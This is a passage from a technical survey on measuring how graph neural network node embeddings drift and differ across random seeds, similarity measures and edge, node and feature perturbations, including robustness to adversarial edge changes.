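In the earlier edge deletion example, without the rescaling, the tree has links of length 1, 1 and 1.41 before the deletion. Afterwards A coincides with B and C with D, so the links are 0, 0 and 2.83. The tree built from the smaller of the before and after distances for each pair of points has a total length of 1.41. One direction gives 3.41 − 1.41 = 2, because two links within subjects shrank from 1 to 0. The other gives 2.83 − 1.41 = 1.41, because the gap between the subjects widened. The two directions usually differ, so it makes sense to average them.

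The shortcut saves a lot of time. On 50,000 images, RTD-Lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36, while RTD ran out of memory. But leaving out the loops has a drawback. When Tulchinskii and colleagues compared one cloud of points with versions split into 2 to 12 clusters, RTD rose steadily with the number of clusters, while RTD-Lite fell steadily. They attribute the fall to the clusters being arranged on a circle, where many small clusters start to resemble one large one.

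Some measures serve narrower purposes, such as the Graph Gram Index for comparing GNN training runs and element-centric similarity for comparing groupings of nodes.

### When a few nodes move far

A larger example has 1,000 nodes in two tight clusters of 500, one at (1, 0) and one at (−1, 0). Small individual offsets give each node distinct neighbours but barely affect the other scores. In one scenario, five nodes from each cluster switch to the other side. In another, the only change is that one node's vector becomes 100 times longer. The table compares both scenarios with the rotated papers. It uses one neighbour for the papers and ten for the larger example, and averages RTD-Lite over both directions.

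| Measure | Does not change under | Four papers rotated | Ten of 1,000 nodes switch clusters | One of 1,000 vectors grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Frobenius distance | – | 1.41 | 0.20 | 3.13 |
| Mean cosine per node | scaling | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, divided by $\lVert Z\rVert_F$ | rotation | 0 | 0.20 | 3.13 |
| CKA | rotation, scaling, shift | 1 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Mean neighbour overlap (cosine) | rotation, scaling | 1 | about 0.96 | 1 |
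| NSA, after centring | rotation, scaling, shift | 0 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| RTD-Lite | rotation, scaling, shift | 0 | about 1 | about 25 |

When the ten nodes switch clusters, they end up among the wrong neighbours, but mean cosine and CKA stay close to 1 and NSA stays close to 0, as they would for stable embeddings. Scores per node show the change. Cosine similarity is −1 for the nodes that moved and 1 for the rest, and NSA per node is 1.98 for the nodes that moved and 0.02 for the rest. The scores of the worst few percent of nodes are therefore worth reporting alongside any average. RTD-Lite changes noticeably, but it would be about as large if only one node had switched, because a single node is enough to bridge the gap between the clusters.

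Global scores can also change sharply when only one embedding moves. Lengthening one vector lowers CKA to 0.11, although the other 999 embeddings stay the same. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that Davari and colleagues could raise or lower CKA at will without changing what a network does. NSA is also sensitive to a single long vector, because it divides by the maximum vector length. *Normalized Space Alignment* recommends dividing by the 0.98 quantile of the lengths instead, which would reduce NSA in this example from 0.99 to 0.27.

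### Do the scores follow errors under attack?

*Normalized Space Alignment* (NSA) tested a GCN and four models designed to resist attacks (SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, GRAND and ProGNN). The attacks changed 5% to 25% of the edges, either after training (evasion) or before it (poisoning). The paper compared each model's output on the clean and attacked graphs. Under poisoning, NSA tracked the misclassification rate as the attack grew stronger, and ranking the models by NSA gave much the same order as earlier robustness studies.

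SVD-GCN was an exception under evasion. It appeared robust by its error rate, but its NSA was high. The paper's analysis of individual nodes showed that SVD-GCN's confidence had fallen, that many more of its nodes lay near a decision boundary, and that it had the highest NSA per node of all five models. Other researchers had already shown that an attack tailored to SVD-GCN makes it fail catastrophically. The change in its embeddings was therefore probably a sign of a weakness that could not be seen from accuracy, though this is only one model.

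Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated the experiment without GNNGuard and added CKA, RTD and RTD-Lite. All four measures broadly followed the errors under both kinds of attack, except for SVD-GCN under evasion, where none of them did, so no measure stood out.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both papers show curves without correlation coefficients. Errors and dissimilarity both tend to grow as an attacker changes more edges, so almost any measure of change would track the errors to some extent. A stricter test would hold the number of changed edges constant and check whether a measure predicts which nodes fail. Elsewhere in *Normalized Space Alignment*, a GCN's "output embedding" means its last layer before the softmax, which holds the class scores. If the attack experiments used the same layer, a link with errors is to be expected and would be little evidence about the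 embedding that the head receives. Under poisoning, the dissimilarity scores also include variation from retraining, and neither paper subtracts the difference between two clean runs.

### Models with the same accuracy

Tulchinskii and colleagues also used Amazon Computers to train a GCN and a ClusterGCN, which is a GCN trained on pieces of the graph. The GCN was 86.77% accurate and the ClusterGCN 86.89%. That gap is about one standard deviation of ClusterGCN's accuracy, so it isn't evidence that the models differ. To check RTD-Lite, the paper compared layers between runs of the same architecture, but it did not compare the GCN's embeddings with the ClusterGCN's. RTD-Lite was lowest for matching layers in all four architectures tested.

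*Normalized Space Alignment* compared different architectures on this dataset, with lower accuracies: 82.57% for the GCN, 82.00% for ClusterGCN and 82.73% for GAT. ClusterGCN's layers were more similar to the GCN's than GAT's were, even though GAT's accuracy was closer to the GCN's. The way a model combines neighbours apparently affected the embeddings in ways that accuracy did not reflect. The task had an even larger effect. When the same architecture was trained once to classify nodes and once to predict links, the layers of the two models had little similarity, especially near the output.

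### How the measures fare on graph models

It is hard to tell which measure is right because nobody knows the true similarity of two sets of embeddings. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this problem, with 24 measures and six tests. Its graph models are GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and P-GNN (which accounts for a node's position), trained on Cora, Flickr and the citation network OGBN-Arxiv.

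Two tests check whether models with less similar embeddings also differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. In three tests, the experimenters train groups of models, and the groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an added "shortcut" feature reveals the label, or how much they altered the training data to make the models robust. A good measure should give higher similarity within a group than between groups. The last test checks whether layers further apart in a network are less similar.

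No measure did best in every case. On graphs, measures based on nearest neighbours did best overall, while CKA, which came first for language models, ranked only 11th. For predicting differences in output on graphs, Klabunde and colleagues recommend representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the similarities between nodes in one embedding with those in the other. The results for GraphSAGE on Flickr, a network of images, show how much a measure's performance depends on the test. The output column gives a rank correlation, and in the other columns 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

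| Measure | Differences in output | Random labels | Shortcut feature | Altered training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, both matrices scaled to norm one | 0.63 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Procrustes, original scale | −0.18 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| RTD | −0.14 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

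The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the matrices keep their original scale, but only one correlates with differences in output. A study that reports "Procrustes distance" without describing its preprocessing is therefore hard to interpret. RTD perfectly separated the models with altered training data, but had no significant correlation with differences in output.

The benchmark includes neither NSA nor RTD-Lite. More importantly, its tests on differently trained models never perturb the input graph of a fixed model, so the rankings are useful for comparing training runs but provide little information about drift. No comparable benchmark exists for drift, so the choice of measure has to depend on how the embeddings will be used.

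| Question | Suitable measure | Watch out for |
|---|---|---|
| How far did a fixed model's embeddings move? | Relative Frobenius distance, plus distance per node | A large shared offset makes the movement look small |
| Did their directions change? | Cosine similarity per node | Changes in length don't show |
| Do two training runs have the same overall geometry? | Procrustes distance or CKA | State the preprocessing; debias CKA for small samples |
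| Would a similarity search return the same nodes? | Neighbour overlap, with the system's own $k$ and distance | The average can hide nodes that lost every neighbour |
| Which nodes changed place between two runs? | NSA per node | Centre first, and scale by a quantile |
| Did clusters merge or split? | RTD, or RTD-Lite for large graphs | One node can change the score a lot |

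## How much do embeddings differ when nothing but the random seed changes?

The variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed is the baseline for any comparison that involves retraining. Suppose a team trains one GNN on a clean graph and another on a noisy copy, and the neighbour overlap between their embeddings is 0.5. If two models trained on the clean graph with different seeds also overlap by 0.5, the experiment has found no effect of the noise.

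A fixed, deterministic model doesn't need a random-seed baseline, because running it twice on the same graph gives identical embeddings and any movement after a perturbation comes from the perturbation. When GraphSAGE samples neighbours at random, the experimenter first has to run the model several times on the unchanged graph to measure how much the sampling alone moves the embeddings. Drift also depends on the model's weights, and a model trained with another seed may react more strongly to the same deleted edge. Supporting a claim about GCNs in general therefore requires training several models with different seeds and comparing each model's embeddings after the perturbation only with its own embeddings from before.

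### Thirty runs of five methods

*The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* used five methods to compute 128-dimensional embeddings of five graphs. It ran each method 30 times on each graph and compared all 435 pairs of runs. HOPE, which factorises a matrix of node similarities, gave almost the same result every time. LINE, node2vec and SDNE start from random values and improve them step by step. After one run's embeddings were rotated to match the other's as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity for these three methods was 0.8 to 0.9, but only 20% to 80% of a node's nearest neighbours were the same in both runs, depending on the dataset.

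GraphSAGE, the only GNN of the five, varied most. Its aligned cosine similarity was around 0.1, and a node's nearest neighbours in one run were almost never its nearest neighbours in another. Both scores are about as low as they can go. Rotating one set of vectors to align it with another always raises their similarity somewhat, so even unrelated random vectors would have an aligned cosine similarity of about 0.15 on the study's protein network (3,890 nodes) and 0.06 on its version of Cora (23,166 nodes, much larger than the usual one).

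On artificial graphs, GraphSAGE scored about 0.4 with 1,000 nodes and lower with more nodes. This decline is weak evidence that GraphSAGE is less stable on large graphs, because the score for random vectors would also fall, from about 0.30 at 1,000 nodes to 0.11 at 8,000.

Classification accuracy hardly varied between runs, but individual predictions did. To find out whether the embeddings or the classifiers caused this, the study trained each type of classifier ten times on one embedding, and once on each of the 30 embeddings. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, was almost deterministic on a single embedding. In most cases, though, fewer than 5% of nodes kept the same prediction across all 30 embeddings, so the embeddings caused AdaBoost's variation. Random forests varied about as much on one embedding as across all 30, so their variation came from the classifier. The comparison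 is slightly uneven because 30 classifiers are less likely than ten to all give a node the same prediction, but that can't explain a gap as large as AdaBoost's.

### More dimensions, more stability?

Schumacher and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 and varied the number of entries per embedding from 4 to 4,096, doubling it each time. They trained more than 150,000 embeddings, with 30 runs for nearly every combination of method, dataset and dimension. The five methods were:

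- ASNE, which learns from a node's neighbours and attributes together
- Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), a GNN trained to match node embeddings to a summary of the whole graph
- GraphSAGE, trained here to predict which nodes share an edge
- node2vec, which learns from random walks
- VERSE, which reproduces a chosen measure of similarity between nodes

The task was to predict node labels in five datasets (Cora, PubMed, the social networks BlogCatalog and Facebook, and a network of Wikipedia pages) and links in the other two (a drug interaction network and a co-authorship network). None of the methods used the labels to train its embeddings. A separate classifier, either logistic regression or a small neural network, then made the predictions from the embeddings.

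Four measures compared the embeddings: aligned cosine similarity, neighbour overlap, second-order cosine similarity and distance correlation, which compares the distances between nodes in one run with those in the other. Four other measures compared the predictions. The table shows the usual trends as the dimension grew.

| Method | Neighbour overlap between runs | Aligned cosine similarity between runs | Accuracy |
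|---|---|---|---|
| ASNE | Rises to a fairly high plateau | Falls, then recovers | Rises, then levels off |
| DGI | Mixed: high on some datasets, low on others | Fairly high, often with a dip at large dimensions | Rises, then levels off |
| GraphSAGE | Rises to a low peak, then falls | Often rises, then falls | Peaks, then often falls |
| node2vec | Rises to a fairly high plateau | High throughout | Rises, then levels off |
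| VERSE | Low, with a peak at middle dimensions | Falls, then partly recovers | Peaks, then often falls |

As the embedding dimension increased, GraphSAGE's neighbour overlap rose and then fell on all seven datasets. Its aligned cosine similarity followed the same pattern on four, but mostly rose on Wikipedia. Adding dimensions is therefore not a reliable way to stabilise GraphSAGE. The experiment doesn't explain the pattern, but part of it may come from the settings, which Schumacher and colleagues tuned at dimension 128 and reused at the other dimensions. They also sampled neighbours when they extracted the final embeddings, so GraphSAGE's scores include variation from that sampling as well as from training.

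The most stable dimension was often not the most accurate one. To check that this wasn't due to chance, Schumacher and colleagues resampled the 30 runs 10,000 times and counted how often the most stable dimension came within one percentage point of the best accuracy. For most combinations of method, dataset and measure, it did so either almost always or almost never. Of the measures, agreement between predictions matched accuracy best, partly because accurate classifiers have less room to disagree. Even when the most stable dimension was nearly as accurate as the best one, the two usually differed, and neither was consistently larger.

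GraphSAGE's results on Wikipedia show why a high stability score needs further checking. The last row uses ten runs and settings tuned for dimension 4,096, while the other rows use 30 runs.

| Dimension | Accuracy | Aligned cosine | Neighbour overlap | Nodes on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.602 | 0.601 | 0.196 | 37.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.204 | 0.896 | 0.185 | 30.0% |
| 4,096, retuned | 0.164 | 0.935 | 0.444 | 4.2% |

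Doubling GraphSAGE's embedding dimension from 2,048 to 4,096 raised aligned cosine similarity by almost half, while accuracy fell sharply and neighbour overlap barely changed. Much of that increase may be chance. The graph has only 2,405 nodes, and in 4,096 dimensions a rotation can bring almost any set of 2,405 vectors close to any other. Evenly spread random vectors would score about 0.85 at this dimension and 0.71 at 2,048. GraphSAGE scored less than 0.71 at 2,048, so its embeddings are not evenly spread and have a different chance level. Shuffling the nodes of one run before aligning it with the other is one way to estimate that level. In the retuned version, the classifier gave 95% to 97% of the test nodes the most common label, so two runs rarely disagreed, but their predictions were nearly useless.

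On artificial graphs, ASNE, node2vec and VERSE needed more dimensions to become stable as the number of nodes grew. Chance may also explain part of this result, because random vectors behave the same way under aligned cosine similarity. But node2vec also showed the pattern under other measures, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

GraphSAGE's scores were generally much higher in 2026 than in 2020. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation and training may partly explain this. A baseline taken from another paper is therefore much less reliable than one's own measurement.

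### The Graph Gram Index

These studies trained GraphSAGE without labels. Morris and colleagues looked at GNNs trained to classify nodes, and introduced the Graph Gram Index (GGI) because comparing every pair of runs was too slow on large graphs. It works as follows:

1. Train the model $N$ times with different seeds.
2. Centre and normalise the embeddings of each run. For vectors of length one, the inner product of two nodes is their cosine similarity.
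3. Average this similarity over the edges of the graph, ignoring all other pairs.
4. Take the standard deviation of the $N$ averages.

With $S$ as the adjacency matrix and $|E|$ as the number of edges, this is

$$s^{(l)}=\frac1{2|E|}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,\big\langle z_i^{(l)},z_j^{(l)}\big\rangle,\qquad \mathrm{GGI}=\mathrm{std}\big(s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(N)}\big)$$

For the earlier example of four papers with one-layer GIN embeddings, the similarities after centring are 0.76 for A–B, −0.60 for A–C and 0.76 for C–D, so $s=0.31$. If a second run produces the same embeddings rotated by 90 degrees, $s$ is still 0.31, so the GGI is 0 without aligning the two runs.

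Morris and colleagues trained each model with 30 seeds. The values below are in hundredths, and lower means more stable. In the Roman-empire dataset, linked nodes mostly have different labels.

| Model | Cora | OGBN-Arxiv | Roman-empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| GCN | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GIN | 6.7 | 3.1 | – |

On the two citation networks, the models rank in the same order, with GAT the most stable and GIN the least. On Roman-empire, GAT is the least stable of the three. A standard deviation estimated from 30 runs has a typical error of about 13%, so the difference between GraphSAGE and GCN on Cora could be chance, but the difference between GAT and GIN is too large for that. For link prediction on a larger citation network, GraphSAGE scored 2.5 and GCN 2.6 with ten seeds, a gap too small to be evidence of a difference.

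The GGI took less than 20 minutes to compute on OGBN-Arxiv, while neighbour overlap took more than a day. But reducing each run to one average loses a lot of information. Suppose three edges have similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 in one run, and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 in the next. Both averages are 0.6, so the GGI is 0, although different nodes are now close together. This may be why neighbour overlap ranked GAT so differently from the GGI on Cora, rating it less stable than GraphSAGE and GCN. A low GGI means that linked nodes are about equally similar on average in every run, but each node's nearest neighbours may still change.

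### Why fixing the seed is not enough

Reusing the same random seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the embeddings would differ with another seed. *RECS* (Al-Sayouri, Koutra and colleagues, 2018) describes its embedding method as completely stable. The method's first step, which chooses a neighbourhood for each node, is deterministic. The second step is normally random, and *RECS* removes the randomness by reusing one seed.

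The same seed doesn't always give the same model, either. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, studied embeddings of knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "France has capital Paris" as labelled edges. Their seven models included one GNN. They varied four sources of randomness one at a time (the starting weights, the order of the training facts, the false facts used as negative examples, and dropout). Each source alone caused about as much variation as all four together. When they fixed every seed and changed only the graphics card, the variation was of similar size. So if the clean models are trained on one machine and the noisy models on another, a difference caused by the hardware could look like an effect of the noise.

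Software can matter too. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio, 2026) used matching software versions to recreate the starting weights of some tuned GNNs, and left out PubMed because its original environment was different.

### How to test against the seed baseline

A practical test starts by training five models on the clean graph and five on the noisy graph, all with different seeds but the same settings and hardware. All ten then embed the clean graph. If the models trained on the noisy graph embedded that graph instead, the comparison would mix the effect of training with drift caused by the noisy input.

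Ten models give 45 pairs: 10 clean–clean, 10 noisy–noisy and 25 clean–noisy. Let $\bar s_{CC}$, $\bar s_{NN}$ and $\bar s_{CN}$ be the average similarities for the three kinds of pair. The part of the difference that retraining variation doesn't explain is

$$E=\frac{\bar s_{CC}+\bar s_{NN}}2-\bar s_{CN}$$

The numbers in this table are invented, and could be neighbour overlaps.

| Case | Clean–clean | Noisy–noisy | Clean–noisy | $E$ | Conclusion |
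|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.00 | No effect beyond the seed |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.13 | Noise led to a different arrangement |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.02 | Noise mainly made training less repeatable |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | The test can't detect an effect |

In case 1, retraining alone changes the embeddings as much as retraining with noise does, so someone who reported only the clean–noisy similarity of 0.61 might wrongly attribute the 0.39 shortfall to noise. Case 3 shows why the noisy–noisy pairs are necessary. Compared with the clean–clean pairs alone, the gap is 0.13, which looks just like the effect in case 2. But the noisy models differ even more from each other than from the clean ones, so they haven't moved to a new shared arrangement. In case 4, the similarity between seeds is already close to zero, as it was for GraphSAGE in 2020,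 so noise could hardly lower it further.

Shuffling the labels "clean" and "noisy" among the ten models and recomputing $E$ tests whether the observed value could be due to chance. There are 126 ways to split ten models into two groups of five. If the real split gives the largest $E$, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three models per group there are only ten splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however large the effect. Reaching the usual 5% threshold requires at least four models per group.

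The test has to shuffle models rather than pairs, because the 25 clean–noisy pairs come from only ten models and one odd model affects five pairs. Copetti and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared the accuracy of seven pretraining methods with that of fixed graph features on PubMed. The pretraining methods shared their seeds and led by 0.24 percentage points on average. Resampling the seeds separately for each method gave an interval from 0.04 to 0.43, which suggests a real advantage. Resampling whole seeds, with all seven methods kept together, widened the interval to −0.05 to 0.54, which includes zero and so no longer suggests a real advantage.

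Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark test with altered training data is stricter. It compares groups of five GNNs, each group trained with a different number of edges deleted at random, and a perfect score requires every pair within a group to be more similar than any pair from different groups. Case 2 could pass, but case 3 would fail because the noisy models resemble the clean ones more than they resemble each other. Failing this test therefore doesn't prove that noise had no effect.

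## Which perturbations are used to test embeddings?

A robustness result holds only for the kind of damage that the experimenter tried. Embeddings that barely move when links go missing may still move a lot when false links appear. Each of the usual perturbations imitates a different fault:

| Perturbation | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| Random edge deletion | Links that nobody recorded |
| Random edge addition | Spam links and mistaken matches |
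| Degree-preserving rewiring | The right number of links to the wrong partners |
| Deletion of central edges | Failure of the links that hold a graph together |
| Node removal | Closed accounts, failed machines |
| Feature noise, shifts and rescaling | Imprecise or badly calibrated measurements |
| Missing features | Unanswered questions, broken sensors |
| Edge changes found by optimisation | An attacker who knows the model |

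### Changing the edges

Random edge deletion does the most harm to methods that use only the edges. When Guo and colleagues deleted half of all edges, DeepWalk and node2vec, which learn from random walks and ignore node features, lost 9.6 and 9.8 percentage points of accuracy on average, while many GNNs lost little. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) found a similar order on a transaction network after removing 25% and 50% of the edges. Embeddings based on closeness in the graph degraded most and GNN embeddings degraded least, perhaps because a GNN can still use a node's own features. Both studies measured prediction performance, so they don't show how much the embeddings themselves changed.

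Some tests delete and add edges at once. *Chasing Label Shifters* (2026) removes 10%, 30% or 50% of the edges and adds the same number at random. The total number of edges stays the same, but well-connected nodes lose many edges and gain few back. Degree-preserving rewiring avoids this by swapping endpoints between two edges. In the graph of four papers, A–B and C–D can become A–D and B–C. Each paper keeps the same number of neighbours, but edge homophily falls from 2/3 to 0 because every edge now joins papers on different subjects.

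Such a swap is mainly useful as a control, because it shows whether a model depends on who is linked to whom or only on how many links each node has. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compared randomly wired networks with networks wired like a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. The connectome-like networks seemed to have an advantage, but it disappeared when the random networks had the same degrees. The result held across five rewired graphs with three seeds each.

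Targeted deletion first removes edges between well-connected nodes or edges that lie on many shortest paths. Choosing these edges requires knowing the graph but not the model.

### Removing nodes

Removing a node also removes all its edges. If a share $q$ of the nodes is removed at random, an edge remains only if both its ends do, so the expected share of lost edges is $1-(1-q)^2$. Deleting 5% of the nodes therefore removes almost 10% of the edges, and deleting half the nodes removes 75%.

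Isolating a node deletes its edges but leaves the node and its features in place, so we can still compare its embedding before and after. In an experiment on synthetic data, *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) found that isolating two nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy below the baseline.

### Changing the features

*Chasing Label Shifters* also adds random noise to each feature in proportion to that feature's own spread:

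$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(x)\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the noise has half the standard deviation of the feature, whatever its units. This makes sense for measurements but less so for word lists. On Cora, it would give every paper a small positive or negative amount of all 1,433 words, which no real document has. Switching a few words on or off would be more realistic.

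A shift adds the same constant to a feature for every node, and a rescaling multiplies the feature by a constant. If we multiply all features by 1.1, every embedding from the bare GIN described earlier becomes 10% longer. The relative Frobenius distance is then 0.1, but the cosine similarity is still 1, so whether the test finds drift depends on the measure.

A model that tolerates feature noise may not tolerate missing edges, and vice versa. UniGraph2, a pretrained graph model in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, lost 5.2 points under the strongest feature noise but only 1.4 with half the edges missing. LLaGA, which connects a graph to a language model, lost more from missing edges than from feature noise.

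Missing features need a separate test. In *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) found that scores on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed fell only once 85% to 90% of the features were missing. On three real datasets of sensors and patients, which have 5 to 15 features per node, performance usually fell with far fewer features missing. They attribute the difference to sparsity, since about 99% of Cora's feature entries are already zero.

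On Cora, the embeddings may well move a lot even though the scores stay steady. The average paper contains about 18 of the dataset's 1,433 words. If half the entries go missing and are replaced with zeros, only about nine entries per paper change, but those are half of the paper's nonzero entries. The relative distance between the old and new features is then $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$.

It also matters which features go missing. For example, a patient may be less likely to report a high weight than a normal one. *Drop the mask! GAMM* (2026) adds cases specific to graphs, in which the gaps depend on a node's position or its neighbours. A change in the pattern of gaps between training and testing can hurt a model even when fewer values are missing. Ferrini and colleagues trained models on data where half the values were missing, mostly extreme ones. In most cases, these models did worse on test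 data with 25% of values missing at random than on test data with the original 50% pattern.

### Worst-case changes under a budget

Random noise shows what typically happens, whereas an optimised attack looks for the most harmful changes within a budget, usually a maximum number of edges to add or delete. In the version that *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* uses, the attacker picks a target node $u$ and tries to lower the probability $p_u$ that the model gives to its true class:

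$$\min_{\hat S}\;p_u(\hat S)-p_u(S)\quad\text{subject to at most } B \text{ changed edges}$$

Trying every combination of edge changes is infeasible. Cora has almost 3.7 million pairs of nodes, which makes more than $10^{30}$ possible sets of five changes. Many attacks therefore use gradients to estimate how much each change would help, then make the most promising one and repeat.

This objective concerns a prediction, and so do those of most attacks. To find the worst case for the embeddings, we would maximise the drift itself:

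$$\max_{\hat S}\;\|\Phi(S,X)-\Phi(\hat S,X)\|_F\quad\text{subject to at most } B \text{ changed edges}$$

The two objectives can select different edges. The four-paper example shows this with two layers of the bare GIN, a head that picks the larger entry and a budget of one edge. An attacker who wants paper D misclassified would add B–D or delete C–D, either of which cuts D's margin from 3 to 1. The drift is 4.7 for the addition and 4.5 for the deletion. An attacker who wants the largest drift would add A–D or B–C, either of which produces a drift of 5.1 but leaves D with a margin of 2.

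The embedding drift caused by an attack on predictions is only a lower bound on the worst-case drift. Exceptions that target the embeddings include Bojchevski and Günnemann's 2019 work on poisoning the graphs from which random-walk methods learn.

Equal budgets don't mean equal damage, since the effect of an edge depends on the degrees and features of the nodes it joins.

### Noise that nobody added on purpose

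Graphs that software extracts from text contain errors that random deletion and addition don't reproduce. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, extracted club memberships from scanned social registers with 28 combinations of text recognition and language models. In samples of false edges from three sets of books, 51% to 96% led to a node that should not exist, such as a misspelled name or two clubs merged into one. The rest linked to the wrong existing node, which is the error that random edge addition imitates.

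Cai and O'Connor then tried to reproduce the effects with simulated errors. The most common models of random error got the direction of the distortions wrong. Models tailored to the observed mistakes did better on direction but overestimated the size at least fourfold. Cai and O'Connor tested graph properties, not embeddings, but an embedding test that only shuffles edges probably has the same weakness.

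Kabal, Harzallah and colleagues (2026) tested embeddings in *Robustness of Graph Self-Supervised Learning to Real-World Noise*. Their framework, NATD-GSSL, extracts a graph from biomedical texts, and they compared this graph with one curated by experts. The extracted graph contains false links, overly general nodes such as "study", and separate nodes for the same concept. It is also split into 6,987 disconnected pieces, while the curated graph is a single piece.

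The researchers trained 36 model configurations separately on each graph, without labels. To classify 1,040 medical terms into eight types, they gave each term the type whose embedding was closest by cosine similarity. This measures the geometry of the embeddings more directly than a trained classification head would. The table shows the best accuracy for each training task.

| Training task | Curated graph | Extracted graph |
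|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct node features | 0.548 | 0.536 |
| Reconstruct the type of each link | 0.558 | 0.304 |
| Tell matching nodes from non-matching ones | 0.384 | 0.403 |
| Text embeddings only, no graph | 0.463 | 0.463 |

The noise seems to have little effect on feature reconstruction, as the accuracy gap of 0.012 between the curated and extracted graphs is about the size of the variation between seeds. The model may have coped with the extracted graph by relying on it less. Training on the extracted graph preserved 86% of the text embeddings' correct classifications and corrected 25% of their errors, compared with 66% and 45% for the curated graph. The two accuracies are similar because the curated graph led to both more corrections and more new mistakes.

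The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extraction errors, because the curated graph has five times as many nodes and 37 times as many edges. The best architecture also differed between the graphs for two of the three training tasks. The experiment shows what a team might lose by using an extracted graph, but it doesn't measure how far noise moves the embeddings of a fixed model.

### Which perturbations have done most damage?

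Fox and Rajamanickam (2019) ran an early test of random noise in *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?*. They built a ring with hundreds of identical house-shaped groups attached, and labelled each node by its place in the structure. A GIN classified the nodes almost perfectly. When they added 25% more edges at random and retrained, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell below 0.5. The result showed that a GNN could be both accurate and fragile, but the setting was extreme because the labels depended on structure and each node's only feature was its number of neighbours, which changes with every edge added to it.

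Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) compared 14 ways of changing edges in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*. They tested nine embedding methods, none of them a GNN, and trained a classifier on the embeddings of CiteSeer and Cora. Random additions did more damage than random deletions up to about 20% of the edges. Beyond that, deletions did more damage, since removing 90% of the edges leaves far less to learn from than adding the same number of false ones.

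At a budget of 20%, the most harmful deletions removed links between well-connected and poorly connected nodes. The most harmful additions joined nodes with different labels or nodes with similar degrees. Knowing the labels gave the attacker no clear advantage over knowing the degrees. On a university database where linked nodes never share a label, a method that removes same-label links and adds different-label ones even reduced the number of errors, because it reinforced the existing pattern.

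Rewiring did the most damage to classification, which may be partly because the random version makes more changes. It deletes an edge and then adds another, so a 20% budget makes twice as many changes as deletion or addition alone. But the label-based version makes only one change each time, either a deletion or an addition, and it also did more damage than the alternatives, so the number of changes is probably not the whole explanation.

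Wei, Moriano and Kannan (2024) provide the main evidence on node removal in *Robustness of shallow graph embedding methods for community detection*. They tested seven methods, again without GNNs, on artificial networks of 1,000 and 10,000 nodes with known communities, and on two real networks. They removed nodes at random or favored those on many shortest paths, and repeated each setting on the artificial networks 50 times. After each removal, they embedded the remaining graph, clustered the embeddings and scored the clusters against the true communities, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

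In one case, with weak communities and 1,000 nodes, removing half the nodes at random lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.35, and targeted removal lowered it to 0.14. On a real email network, node2vec's score fell by about 0.02 under random removal but from 0.41 to 0.31 under targeted removal. Node2vec and locally linear embedding, which places each node near a combination of its neighbours, were the most robust across all settings on the artificial networks.

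Both studies suggest that which edges or nodes are removed can matter as much as how many. But both learned new embeddings after every perturbation, so their results include variation from retraining and don't measure drift.

### A test from start to finish

To measure drift in a GNN, the models have to stay fixed while the input changes:

1. **Train and freeze.** Train about five models on the clean graph with different seeds, then freeze the weights and any constants for scaling features. Switch dropout off.
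2. **Keep node identities.** Give every node a permanent ID and use it to match embeddings. If nodes disappear, compare the survivors. If new nodes appear, report their number separately.
3. **Sweep noise levels.** Change, for example, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. At 0%, the drift of a deterministic model has to be zero. If it isn't, there is a mistake in the set-up.
4. **Repeat the noise.** Draw about 20 damaged graphs at each level and run every model on each. The six levels above zero require 600 runs per type of noise but no further training.
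5. **Record drift and accuracy together.** Use the same nodes and the original head each time.
6. **Report the distribution over nodes.** Give the median and the 95th percentile as well as the mean, and separate nodes with few neighbours from those with many.

*AdvSynGNN* (2026) uses a convenient measure for step 5, the distance each node moves relative to the length of its original embedding:

$$r_v=\frac{\|h_v-h_v'\|}{\|h_v\|}$$

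On a protein network with a 10% perturbation, the mean was 0.38 for a GCN and 0.13 for the paper's own model, trained to withstand such changes. The measure is unreliable when an embedding is close to zero, which can happen after a ReLU. Dividing by the average length over all nodes instead avoids this problem.

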